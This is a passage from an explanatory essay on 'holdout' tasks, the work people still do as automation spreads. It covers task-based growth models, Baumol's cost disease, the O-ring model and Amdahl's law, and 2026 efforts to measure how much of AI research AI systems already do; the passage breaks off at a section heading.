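# Holdout tasks: which parts of cognitive work are automated last, and what they mean for AI research

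## What a holdout task is

A holdout task is one that people still do after machines have taken over most of the tasks around it. The idea belongs to the economics of automation, which treats a job as a collection of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Holdout tasks matter for artificial intelligence because AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones, and the speed of that process may depend on the tasks researchers still have to do themselves.

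In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) considers what happens when software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping. The work that remains, mostly handling exceptions, solving problems and talking to clients, makes up the clerk's holdout tasks.

Something similar has happened to programmers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Engineers still direct the work and review the result, so review is a holdout task, and it has become a new bottleneck.

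### Jobs as sets of tasks

Economists call the framework behind this the task-based model. Autor and Thompson (2026) state its premise in *Beyond Job Displacement*: "Every job is a bundle of tasks." A radiologist reads X-rays, but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff and keeps up with medical research. In this model, automation means transferring one of these tasks from a person to a machine. A program that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist therefore takes over one task, and the rest of the job remains. Research projects are also bundles of tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back overall progress.

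How strongly they do so depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. Two tasks are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. For example, a firm that chases late payments by email and telephone can drop the calls if software sends enough emails. They are complements if extra work on one cannot readily make up for too little of the other. Entering ten times as many invoices, for instance, does not settle a disputed one. Economists measure how readily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, and call tasks complements when σ is below 1.

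In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that a person and a machine are perfect substitutes within any one task, and that different tasks are complements. A machine can therefore replace the person in a given task, but no amount of machine work on other tasks makes up for one that nobody has done. They also find that the main gain from automation comes from moving a task from human labour, which improves slowly, to machines, which improve fast. A holdout task does not get this gain while people still do it.

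The standard version of the model treats tasks as independent of each other, which is a simplification. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as an ordered sequence of steps. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. A firm could have AI do the middle three steps in one go, with the data scientist checking only the draft. Giving the data-fetching back to a person would add a second checkpoint, so the firm may leave it with AI even if the person is better at that step. Their data on occupations fit this: AI is more likely to do a given step in jobs where it also does the neighbouring ones. So a step surrounded by human work may hold out longer than its difficulty would suggest. (In their model a person always checks the last step of a chain, which makes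 checking a holdout by assumption.)

The literature has several names for tasks that hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti call them "weak links", a term they trace to Michael Kremer (1993) and Charles Jones (2011), and they note that Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) wrote of "bottlenecks". Autor asks which tasks are "bottlenecks to automation" in *LAIbor Economics* (2026), a set of lecture slides. Toner, Beers and colleagues write of "hard-to-automate tasks" in *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of an expert workshop on automating AI research. They also borrow Amdahl's law from computing, the principle that speeding up some parts of a system brings diminishing returns because the other parts come to limit its overall speed.

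These words overlap in meaning but aren't synonyms. A shortage of computer chips can be a bottleneck, but it isn't a task. A weak link may be a task that machines already do, but badly. "Holdout" refers only to who does the work. A holdout limits overall output only if it is a complement to the other tasks and people cannot do enough of it.

### Why a task stays human

The simplest reason is that no machine can do the task well enough. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. The researchers named reliability, open-ended planning, long-context reasoning, deep reasoning and novelty as obstacles, and all of them expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. Such judgements can date quickly. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested models on designing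 experiments and drawing conclusions from them, and the best model beat the human expert baseline. The test covered only eight problems, which the models did not choose, so much of research remains untested, but the result is evidence against the view that only implementation was within reach.

People keep doing other tasks because a machine would cost more. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches a task to a machine once the machine does it at least as cheaply as a person. Suppose a reviewer earns $60 an hour and checks six documents an hour, so each check costs $10. A machine that costs $30 an hour to run and checks two documents an hour costs $15 per check, so the firm keeps the reviewer. The firm switches once the machine's running cost falls to $20 an hour or its speed rises to three documents an hour. Firms can also automate only part of a task. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026)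 treats how much of a task to automate as the strategic question, so a machine could do the easy part and a person the rest.

People also keep tasks that a machine could do at an acceptable price. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) reviews studies finding that workers often prefer to keep judgement, coordination and dealing with other people, while they accept more AI in repetitive digital work. Sometimes people keep a task because a rule or an institution requires it. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses a language model to sort the tasks of UK Civil Service teams, with instructions to exclude tasks that need human authority or trust built through an ongoing human relationship.

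Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw the line slightly differently, with a definition that combines ability and cost. They call research automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. They add that automatable research will not necessarily be automated, because regulation or slow diffusion could keep people in the work. Although slow diffusion (organisations take time to adopt what already works) is not quite a choice or a rule, it belongs with them because a better or cheaper machine would not by itself remove it.

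In practice, a task can resist automation for more than one reason. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) sorts the advantages that people retain over AI into physical skill, interpersonal relations, institutional authority and tacit judgement. A better model might acquire tacit judgement, but an institution would still have to grant it authority. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer already reads proposed code changes. Human review may persist because the automated reviewer misses bugs, or because the company wants a person to be accountable for the changes it accepts. Forecasting how long human review will last requires knowing which reason applies.

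### Last, never and most valuable

Machines may eventually take over even the last holdout tasks, but some models include tasks that they never take over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that people keep doing some physical tasks indefinitely if total computing power has a ceiling and replacing the people who do an essential task would take more computing power than that ceiling allows. The proof does not hold without the ceiling.

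It may be difficult to tell a late task from a permanent one by watching the economy. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which machines eventually do everything, one in which people always do a small set of tasks, and one in between. In the long run, growth is explosive in the first and slow in the second, but output per person looks much the same in all three for the next 75 years. They stress that their numbers are very preliminary, so the exact span is uncertain.

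The human work in a holdout task can also shrink towards zero without reaching it. *Full automation is a slippery metric*, a 2024 forum post, gives the example of driverless cars with remote human monitors. The monitors intervene less often as the cars improve, but driving would not be fully automated even if a single person oversaw all the cars. The amount of human work per unit of output is usually more informative than whether any human work is left.

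The last task to be automated is also not always the most valuable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10% and become far more productive. Gans says this is only one possibility. Lawyers who hand over 90% of their work might have less to do, and clients might need fewer of them. Drawing on Autor and Thompson, he adds that much depends on which tasks are automated first. When the clerk's routine bookkeeping is automated, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and wages can rise. If software instead takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people can do the rest, and wages may fall. The remaining tasks are holdouts in both cases. The order in which tasks are automated depends on how machines compare with people at each one, while the value of the remaining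 tasks depends on how much the rest of the work needs them and how many people can do them.

### How AI research works

Most AI research runs in a cycle. A team first chooses one question from many, such as whether a language model would learn more if it saw its training text in a different order. The team then designs an experiment, say training two small models that are identical except for the order of the text. Someone writes the code, starts the runs on a cluster of chips and watches for crashes. When the runs finish, the team judges whether the difference is real or noise. If it looks real, they decide whether to scale up the method, which means using far more computing power to try it on a large model. They then use what they learned to choose the next question.

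Toner and colleagues divide this work between two roles that often overlap. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs and fix bugs. The workshop report also arranges the work on a ladder of roughly increasing difficulty for AI, starting with engineering, followed by conducting experiments, ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. The upper rungs are the natural place to look for holdouts. In January 2026, the report's authors knew of no benchmarks for the top two.

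Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer list, breaking the cycle into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI warns that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. For instance, AI systems that communicate in other ways may not need to write a memo of key takeaways, so that task could disappear without anyone automating it. New tasks can also appear. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs contributions AI cannot yet make.

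The cycle's most important inputs here are researchers, experiment compute (computing power for trying out ideas) and inference compute (computing power for running trained models, including the AI systems that do research). Cunningham and colleagues also include data and the compute for training final models. They cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. This gap matters because automated researchers run on inference compute.

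One main output is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Doubling algorithmic efficiency halves the training compute needed to produce an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues say that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when all stages of training are included.

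METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure, the time horizon, to track what the resulting models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. At that rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, but the model does not necessarily run for that long. Long horizons are weaker evidence about holdouts than they may seem because, as Toner and colleagues note, tests underrepresent "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, depend on a lot of context or involve other people.

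Four parts of the research cycle are the main candidates for holdouts. Idea generation is coming up with hypotheses and methods that nobody has tried. Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth the effort. Checking results means establishing whether code, an experiment or a finished paper is right. Setting goals means deciding what the research is for and approving the major steps towards it. People may keep that last task even if machines become good at it.

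## How a few human tasks can limit total output

How much the four candidate holdouts slow AI research depends on how much the rest of the work relies on them. The economists William Baumol and Michael Kremer and the computer designer Gene Amdahl each studied a version of this problem decades ago.

### Baumol, Kremer and Amdahl

In the 1960s, Baumol set out to explain why live performance kept getting more expensive. A string quartet needs four musicians and about as much playing time as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker now produces far more per hour than one did then. Musicians' pay has to roughly keep up with factory pay, or people would stop becoming musicians, so concerts get more expensive relative to goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

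The same mechanism can slow growth. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and people want one concert for every car. A concert and a car take equal amounts of work, so 50 workers make each. If car-making becomes ten times as productive, about 9 workers can make the cars while 91 put on concerts, and the output of both rises by 82%. If making cars took no work, all 100 workers could put on concerts and output would double. Output could then grow only if concerts took less work.

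Kremer's O-ring model, from 1993, is about quality. Its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the value of a product is proportional to the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together:

value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the share of the product's value that remains after the task. Ten tasks at 99% give 90% of the full value. If one of them drops to 50%, the value falls to 46%, and perfecting the other nine raises it only to 50%. Kremer also assumed that several mediocre workers cannot replace one good one, so a firm cannot fix the weak task by assigning more people to it.

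Amdahl's law, from 1967, is about time. If a fraction p of a job can run s times faster and the rest cannot speed up at all, then the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Say a program takes 100 minutes, of which 90 can be split across processors. With ten processors it takes 19 minutes, about five times faster. With a thousand it takes just over 10 minutes, and no number of processors makes it more than ten times faster.

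Amdahl's law and the concert example both assume fixed proportions. Every run needs its serial ten minutes, and every car needs its concert. A research team can usually vary its proportions. When coding takes less effort, the team can run more experiments per idea or build better tools for reading the results. How much extra output it gets this way depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

### The ceiling on output

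*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the task-based model to AI research. Older growth models add up all research effort into one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Splitting research into complementary tasks avoids this result for research as a whole, although quantity can still make up for quality within a single task, a substitution Kremer ruled out.

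The formula that combines the tasks is the constant-elasticity production function. If r is the amount of work done on a task, measured in researchers, total research output is

R = [average over all tasks of r^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The exponents are easier to read at σ = 0.5, where both equal −1. The formula then says to take one divided by r for every task, average the results, and divide one by that average. (This is the harmonic mean, which small values dominate.)

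Suppose 100 researchers do 100 tasks, one each, with a total output of 1. AI then takes over 90 of the tasks and does them in unlimited quantity. One divided by an unlimited quantity is zero, so those 90 tasks add nothing to the average. If the remaining ten tasks still have one person each, the average is 0.1 and output is 10. If the 90 displaced researchers join the remaining tasks, each task has ten people, the average falls to 0.01 and output is 100.

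The general case works the same way. Let L be the number of researchers and α the automated share. Whenever σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task done in unlimited quantity contributes nothing to the average. Once people have moved, each remaining task gets L/(1−α) of human work, and these tasks make up a fraction 1−α of the total. Putting both into the formula gives

(1−α)^(σ/(σ−1)) × L/(1−α) = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

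Tadepalli proves that research output cannot exceed this amount, however much computing power is available. If people cannot move between tasks, each remaining task keeps its original staff, and the ceiling is lower, at L(1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, because enough work on the automated tasks can raise output without limit.

The table gives the ceiling when people still do 10% of the tasks, as a multiple of the all-human level.

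| σ | People stay in their old tasks | People move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 (no gain) | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 370 |
| 0.83 | 76,000 | 760,000 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Moving people to the remaining tasks raises the ceiling tenfold in every row that has one, because each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. The tenfold limit at σ near 0 is the same as the limit Amdahl's law gives for a job that is 90% parallel.

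The table also shows that the limit on output depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for the tasks of AI research. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83. A 10% holdout limits output severely at the low end of that range but hardly matters at the high end. The central value and the upper end come from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy. Estimates of a related quantity, how easily computing power replaces research labour, range from not at all to very easily.

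### When AI labour is limited

The ceiling assumes unlimited AI labour, but AI companies have a limited number of chips. Suppose the AI systems supply 100 times as much research labour as the 100 people do, and σ is 0.5. If AI can do half of the 100 tasks, each automated task gets the equivalent of 200 researchers, each human task gets two people, and output is about 4 times the all-human level. If AI can do 90 tasks, each automated task gets the equivalent of 111 researchers, each human task gets ten people, and output is 55 times the all-human level. If AI can do 99 tasks, all 100 people work on the last one, and output is 101 times the all-human level.

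| Tasks AI can do | Ceiling | AI labour 100×, people move | AI labour 100×, people do not move | AI labour 200×, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 100 | 55 | 9 | 71 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 101 | 51 | 200 |

When AI can do half the tasks, output is already close to its ceiling, so doubling the AI labour adds almost nothing. Only automating more tasks, or putting more people on the remaining ones, would raise output much.

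At 90%, output is 55 times the all-human level if the people who used to write code can do the holdout work, and 9 times if they are idle instead. *GATE* lets its users assume either that displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they leave the labour force for good. Real laboratories are presumably somewhere in between. A good programmer may be able to learn to check experiments, but choosing a research direction could take years of experience. Extra people also add less when a task is hard to divide, since ten people reviewing the same result do not review it ten times as well. The figures that assume people move are therefore probably too high for such tasks.

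Once 99% of tasks are automated, human labour no longer limits output. The ceiling is 10,000, but output is only 101, and doubling the AI labour nearly doubles it. Tadepalli shows that output can never exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, which is 101 here, so automating the last task would add nothing. Past a certain share (100/101 in this example), AI labour is spread so thinly that output is higher if people go back to doing some of the tasks that AI can do.

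Automating one more task therefore does two things. It concentrates people on fewer tasks, which raises output, and it spreads the machines over more of them, which lowers the amount of machine work per task. While people are scarce relative to machines, the first effect is larger. (Whether progress in AI can keep speeding itself up depends on how fast both the automated share and the supply of AI labour grow.)

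### The US economy since 1950

Machines have been taking over tasks in the wider economy for much longer than in AI research, so its history offers a test of the model. Jones and Tonetti run this test for the United States, using data on private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software) from 1987 to 2017.

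They set σ at 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour almost always find an elasticity below 1, and one meta-analysis they cite puts the mean at 0.3. Firms in these studies could change which tasks they automated, so the estimates should be an upper bound on σ itself.

The price of computing provides separate evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US income has fallen from a peak of around 4.3% during the dot-com boom to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much more of it as its price fell that its share of income would have risen. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives an example of work that computing hasn't replaced: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

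Jones and Tonetti want to explain growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output growth left over after counting the additional machines and workers. They split it into a baseline and a boost from automation:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity growth. The boost depends on how much faster machines improve than people do, weighted by the share of income that goes to machines.

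National statistics do not record how fast people improve at individual tasks. Output per worker rises when people get better at their tasks, but also when machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Separating these effects requires knowing how quickly machines have been taking over tasks and how much labour those tasks used.

For the amount of labour, they assume that the tasks machines take over at any given time use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and the reverse. If people are slow at a task, it uses a lot of labour, and a machine is more likely to have the advantage. The assumption matters because if machines had mostly taken over tasks that used little labour, automation would have freed fewer people, and more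 of the growth would have to come from people improving.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises published material, to estimate the speed of automation. They had considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but this would have been a huge job, and it would have been hard to keep the methods consistent. The instructions they gave the tool are in an appendix to their January 2026 draft. For each industry, the tool first listed a hundred or more essential tasks that already existed decades ago and that people could do in principle. It then classified each task as automated or not, year by year, and broke partly automated tasks into smaller ones.

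By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks at this rate adds about 2.4 percentage points a year to labour's productivity (1.7 divided by 0.7). That slightly exceeds the total growth in labour's productivity, 2.3% a year, so people getting better and other sources can have added almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at −0.1% a year at most. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average, so machines must have improved about 3.7 points a year faster than people. Across all the industries they studied, the gap is at least 3 points.

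They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They estimate that 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. This is Baumol's cost disease across a whole economy. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but their output would have become so cheap that it made up little of the economy's total value. In the January draft, which used σ = 0.5, capital's share of income in 2023 falls from 42% to 0.4% in this scenario.

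The 87% estimate is less certain than it looks. The January draft reported a loss of 134%, which could exceed 100% because the baseline was negative. Most of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the lower σ. The January draft also reports a loss of 45% at σ = 0 and 284% at σ = 0.75. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate also lowers the loss to 45%. The paper calls the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in its results. I trust the direction of the finding, that freezing automation would have eliminated a large part of growth, much more than its size.

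How much of past growth automation explains also depends on what counts as automation. Since a machine costs the same as a person at the moment a firm switches, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. One could therefore say that automation explains none of past growth if only the switch counts, or most of it if the machine's later improvement counts too. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the authors' February talk, puts the share at around half.

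In the January draft's calibration, people did 19% of the tasks in private business in 2023, by ChatGPT's count, but received 58% of the income. When tasks are complements, the scarce ones are expensive, and much of the economy's spending goes to them.

The January draft also calculates how much the US would gain if one part of the economy became infinitely productive overnight and nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2% of output, and at σ = 0.5 unlimited software would raise output by only 2%. If AI did all cognitive work, which the draft takes to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 50%. At σ = 0.25 it would rise by 14%, and at σ = 0.75 by 238%. These figures are closer to the case in which people stay in their old tasks. They leave out what displaced workers would do next, so they could understate the gain considerably.

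Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas, and new ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the broad pattern since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, and incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. This happens only once machines take over the last weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to differences in how seriously they take weak links.

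### How growth continues while people still do some tasks

The US economy could keep growing for seventy years while people still did many of its tasks because the ceiling that holdouts put on output rises as more tasks are automated. Each time machines take over a task, the people who did it can help with the rest. At σ = 0.5, if machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises by about 4% a year. This can go on indefinitely without the share of tasks done by people ever reaching zero.

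Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over complementary tasks. In their model, steady automation can produce steady growth, and rapid progress in some tasks does not make growth explosive while other essential tasks improve slowly. However, growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti point out that the 2017 model keeps the productivity of machines at each task constant and takes the pace of automation as given. Their own model lets machines improve, and makes the pace of automation depend on how quickly they improve.

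On this view, a research laboratory that always needed humans for one task could still speed up as long as that task kept shrinking. A task that neither shrank nor got easier would stop the speedup, but it is an open question whether such tasks exist.

### Whether machines take over all bottleneck work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that human tasks do not limit total output in the long run, at least among the tasks that growth depends on. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. A task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless either the amount of the task or the value of an extra unit of it also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, logistics, decision-making and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows, without its price rising without limit. He suggests hospitality,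 arts and crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

This definition of a bottleneck is broader than that of a complement. In the constant-elasticity formula, every task is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense at any finite σ. If one task stays fixed while everything else grows, an extra unit of that task keeps gaining value, even when σ is above 1 and output has no ceiling. Work can be supplementary only under a different kind of production function, in which people eventually stop caring much about having more of something.

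He assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives, by which he means that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of computing. He also assumes that total computing power grows without limit.

Suppose only people do some bottleneck task, such as reviewing research results. An AI system could also do it, but an hour's worth of review would use computing that could otherwise produce $1,000 of output. As long as another hour of review is worth only $200, it makes sense to leave the task to people. But as computing power grows, the other tasks grow with it while the supply of human review stays fixed, so the value of another hour of review keeps rising. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing in other uses settles at a constant. The hour of review is therefore eventually worth more than $1,000, and the economy starts to use computing for it.

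Machines therefore end up doing every bottleneck task, though people may still work alongside them. Once this has happened, human and machine labour simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (computing power + the computing power that people's work saves)

where A is a constant. This is close to what happened at the end of the worked example above, where output could not exceed human and AI labour combined. People still earn wages, but never more than the cost of the computing it would take to replace them, and their share of total income goes to zero.

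Restrepo extends the result to science. If scientific work also runs on computing, technology improves at the growth rate of computing power divided by β, a number that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With computing power growing by 20% a year and β equal to 2, technology would improve by 10% a year and output would grow by 30%. This is extremely fast by historical standards, but it isn't an explosion, because the model takes the growth of computing power as given.

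In Restrepo's account of the transition, machines take over tasks gradually if computing is scarce, starting with the ones that need the least computing. If computing is plentiful and better algorithms are the constraint, each task is automated as soon as someone works out how. People who do the last unautomated tasks can then earn a large premium, which disappears abruptly when their own task is automated. The proof gives no dates in either case. A task that people keep doing for thirty years would be a very important holdout, even if he is right about where the economy ends up.

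### Physical work and a changing σ

Restrepo assumes that computers can control machinery well enough to do physical work, and he counts the energy needed as part of computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* disputes this. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost, people keep doing it however much computing power there is. In a simple version of the model, where cognitive and physical work each have a weight of one half and σ is 1, labour keeps half of all income. Output still grows without limit, but more slowly, at half the growth rate of computing power.

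The paper also has a numerical example in which physical work can be automated, but replacing an hour of it takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. The example assumes that computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. These inputs are very rough, but the example illustrates how a large computing requirement can delay automation, possibly for generations, without overturning Restrepo's conclusion. That conclusion fails only if the requirement is infinite or computing power stops growing.

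I find the delay more plausible than the permanent exception, because I find it hard to see why a machine could never do what a human body does, given enough engineering. The delay may matter less for research on AI software, which is mostly done on computers, than for building the chips and data centres that the software runs on.

All the ceilings above treat σ as a fixed number, the same at every stage of automation and for every pair of tasks. Another objection is that σ only reflects how people currently organise work, and they can reorganise it. For example, a laboratory short of people who are good at choosing experiments might, if experiments became cheap enough, run most of the candidates and keep the ones that worked. Judgement would then be easier to replace than it is now, and σ would be higher. In the table above, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.61 raises the ceiling from 27 to 370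 times the all-human level.

σ could also fall. As automation proceeds, the tasks that people can work around may be the first to stop mattering, which would leave a core of tasks for which there is no substitute. An estimate from the middle of the process would then be too optimistic about the end.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes related work by the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell groups tasks into sequences and finds that automation has a large effect only once machines do most of the tasks in a sequence. One plausible reason is that work passed back and forth between people and machines repeatedly has to wait for the people. A model with a single σ, fitted to the modest effects of AI so far, would miss the jump that comes when most tasks are automated. According to the newsletter, recent models that start from these modest effects imply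 labour savings of at most 40% even under full automation, which seems far too low. If Trammell is right, the gains will come later, but faster, than in the standard model.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its model, *GATE*, has a fixed set of tasks, whereas real tasks may complement each other in complicated ways, and new ones may appear as automation proceeds. New tasks are a particular problem for this kind of model. Jones and Tonetti observe that when tasks are complements, adding a new one can easily reduce output, because one more thing has to go right. They avoid the problem by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so that a satellite-guided tractor is another way of tilling soil. This works reasonably well for farming, but less obviously for AI research, where a new method can create a kind of work that nobody did before.

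## Which AI research tasks people still did in 2026

The ceiling that holdouts put on research output depends on both σ and the automated share. In 2026, three organisations tried to find out how much of AI research was automated. Epoch AI published a list of research tasks in June and rated each one. In September, Anthropic rated its own work on the same scale, and OpenAI described how its researchers use agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, running code and using other software as they go). Both companies reported that AI did much of the coding and a growing part of the work of running experiments, while people chose the goals and approved the major steps. Their accounts are less useful for estimating the automated share.

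### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Forecasts of automated AI research usually extrapolate easily measured quantities, such as computing power or METR's time horizon. Epoch AI argues that these proxies miss much of the job. A model might be able to fine-tune a small language model (train it a bit further on new data) but not coordinate five projects at once when there is no clear criterion for success. With a list of the job's tasks, forecasters could see which ones an improvement affects.

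Existing lists of job tasks are too coarse to show which parts of AI research people still do. In O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs, "Computer and Information Research Scientists" is about the closest match to an AI researcher. Its first listed task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI researcher does.

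The new list divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running them, analysing the results, and communicating. The running phase covers monitoring training runs, operating the hardware, and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times. It went into more detail on tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

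The table gives the rating scale. Its last column gives an invented example in which a person and an AI system look after a training run.

| Level | Label | What the AI system does | Looking after a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | A person watches the run alone |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | A person asks a chatbot what an error message means |
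| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs, and a person reads them and decides what to do |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins up the pieces | AI finds the cause of a crash and drafts a fix when a person asks |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI deals with crashes as they come, and a person approves each restart |
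| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task end to end with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run going until it finishes, and nobody watches |

Epoch AI's researchers drew up the list from a literature review and brainstorming, and they rated the tasks by their own judgement, which they call quite subjective. They don't work at the companies whose research they describe, so they can probably judge what AI can do better than what staff there let it do.

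A list like this is more useful for finding holdouts than for calculating what share of the work AI can do. Suppose it has eight coding tasks that AI can do and two planning tasks that it can't. AI can do 80% of the tasks on the list, but merging the eight coding tasks into four would lower that to 67% without changing the work. A meaningful share requires weighting the tasks, and the weights have to come from inside a company.

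### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has the internal records that Epoch AI lacks. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes how the company built its R&D Automation Index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned each task a level on Epoch AI's scale.

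In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5. At least 64% was therefore at level 3, where AI did large parts of each task and a person still made the decisions.

The significance of the zero at level 5 depends on how that level is defined. Mint describes a level 5 system as one that would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. Epoch AI's definition requires only that AI does the task end to end. Some small jobs, such as tidying up a file of code, might meet Epoch AI's definition but not Mint's.

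The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. Ratings come in whole levels, so a task adds nothing to the 26% until its rating rises from level 3 to level 4. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved many of them up at about the same time. For the same reason, extending a straight line through the two figures would not give a reliable date for reaching 100%.

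According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Claude might underrate a person's contribution after reading a confident summary written by another Claude, or overrate it by giving the person credit for a decision that was really a formality. Separating the investigator from the rater helps somewhat, but two versions of the same model probably share many blind spots. Anthropic could check the ratings by having staff rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publishing how often the two agree.

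A bigger worry for the study of holdouts is that the tasks came from written records, which contain plenty of evidence about code, experiments and bug fixes but less about a conversation in which two senior researchers drop a project, or the week someone spends wondering what to try next. If choosing goals is a holdout, a sample of documents could easily underrepresent it.

### OpenAI's research intern

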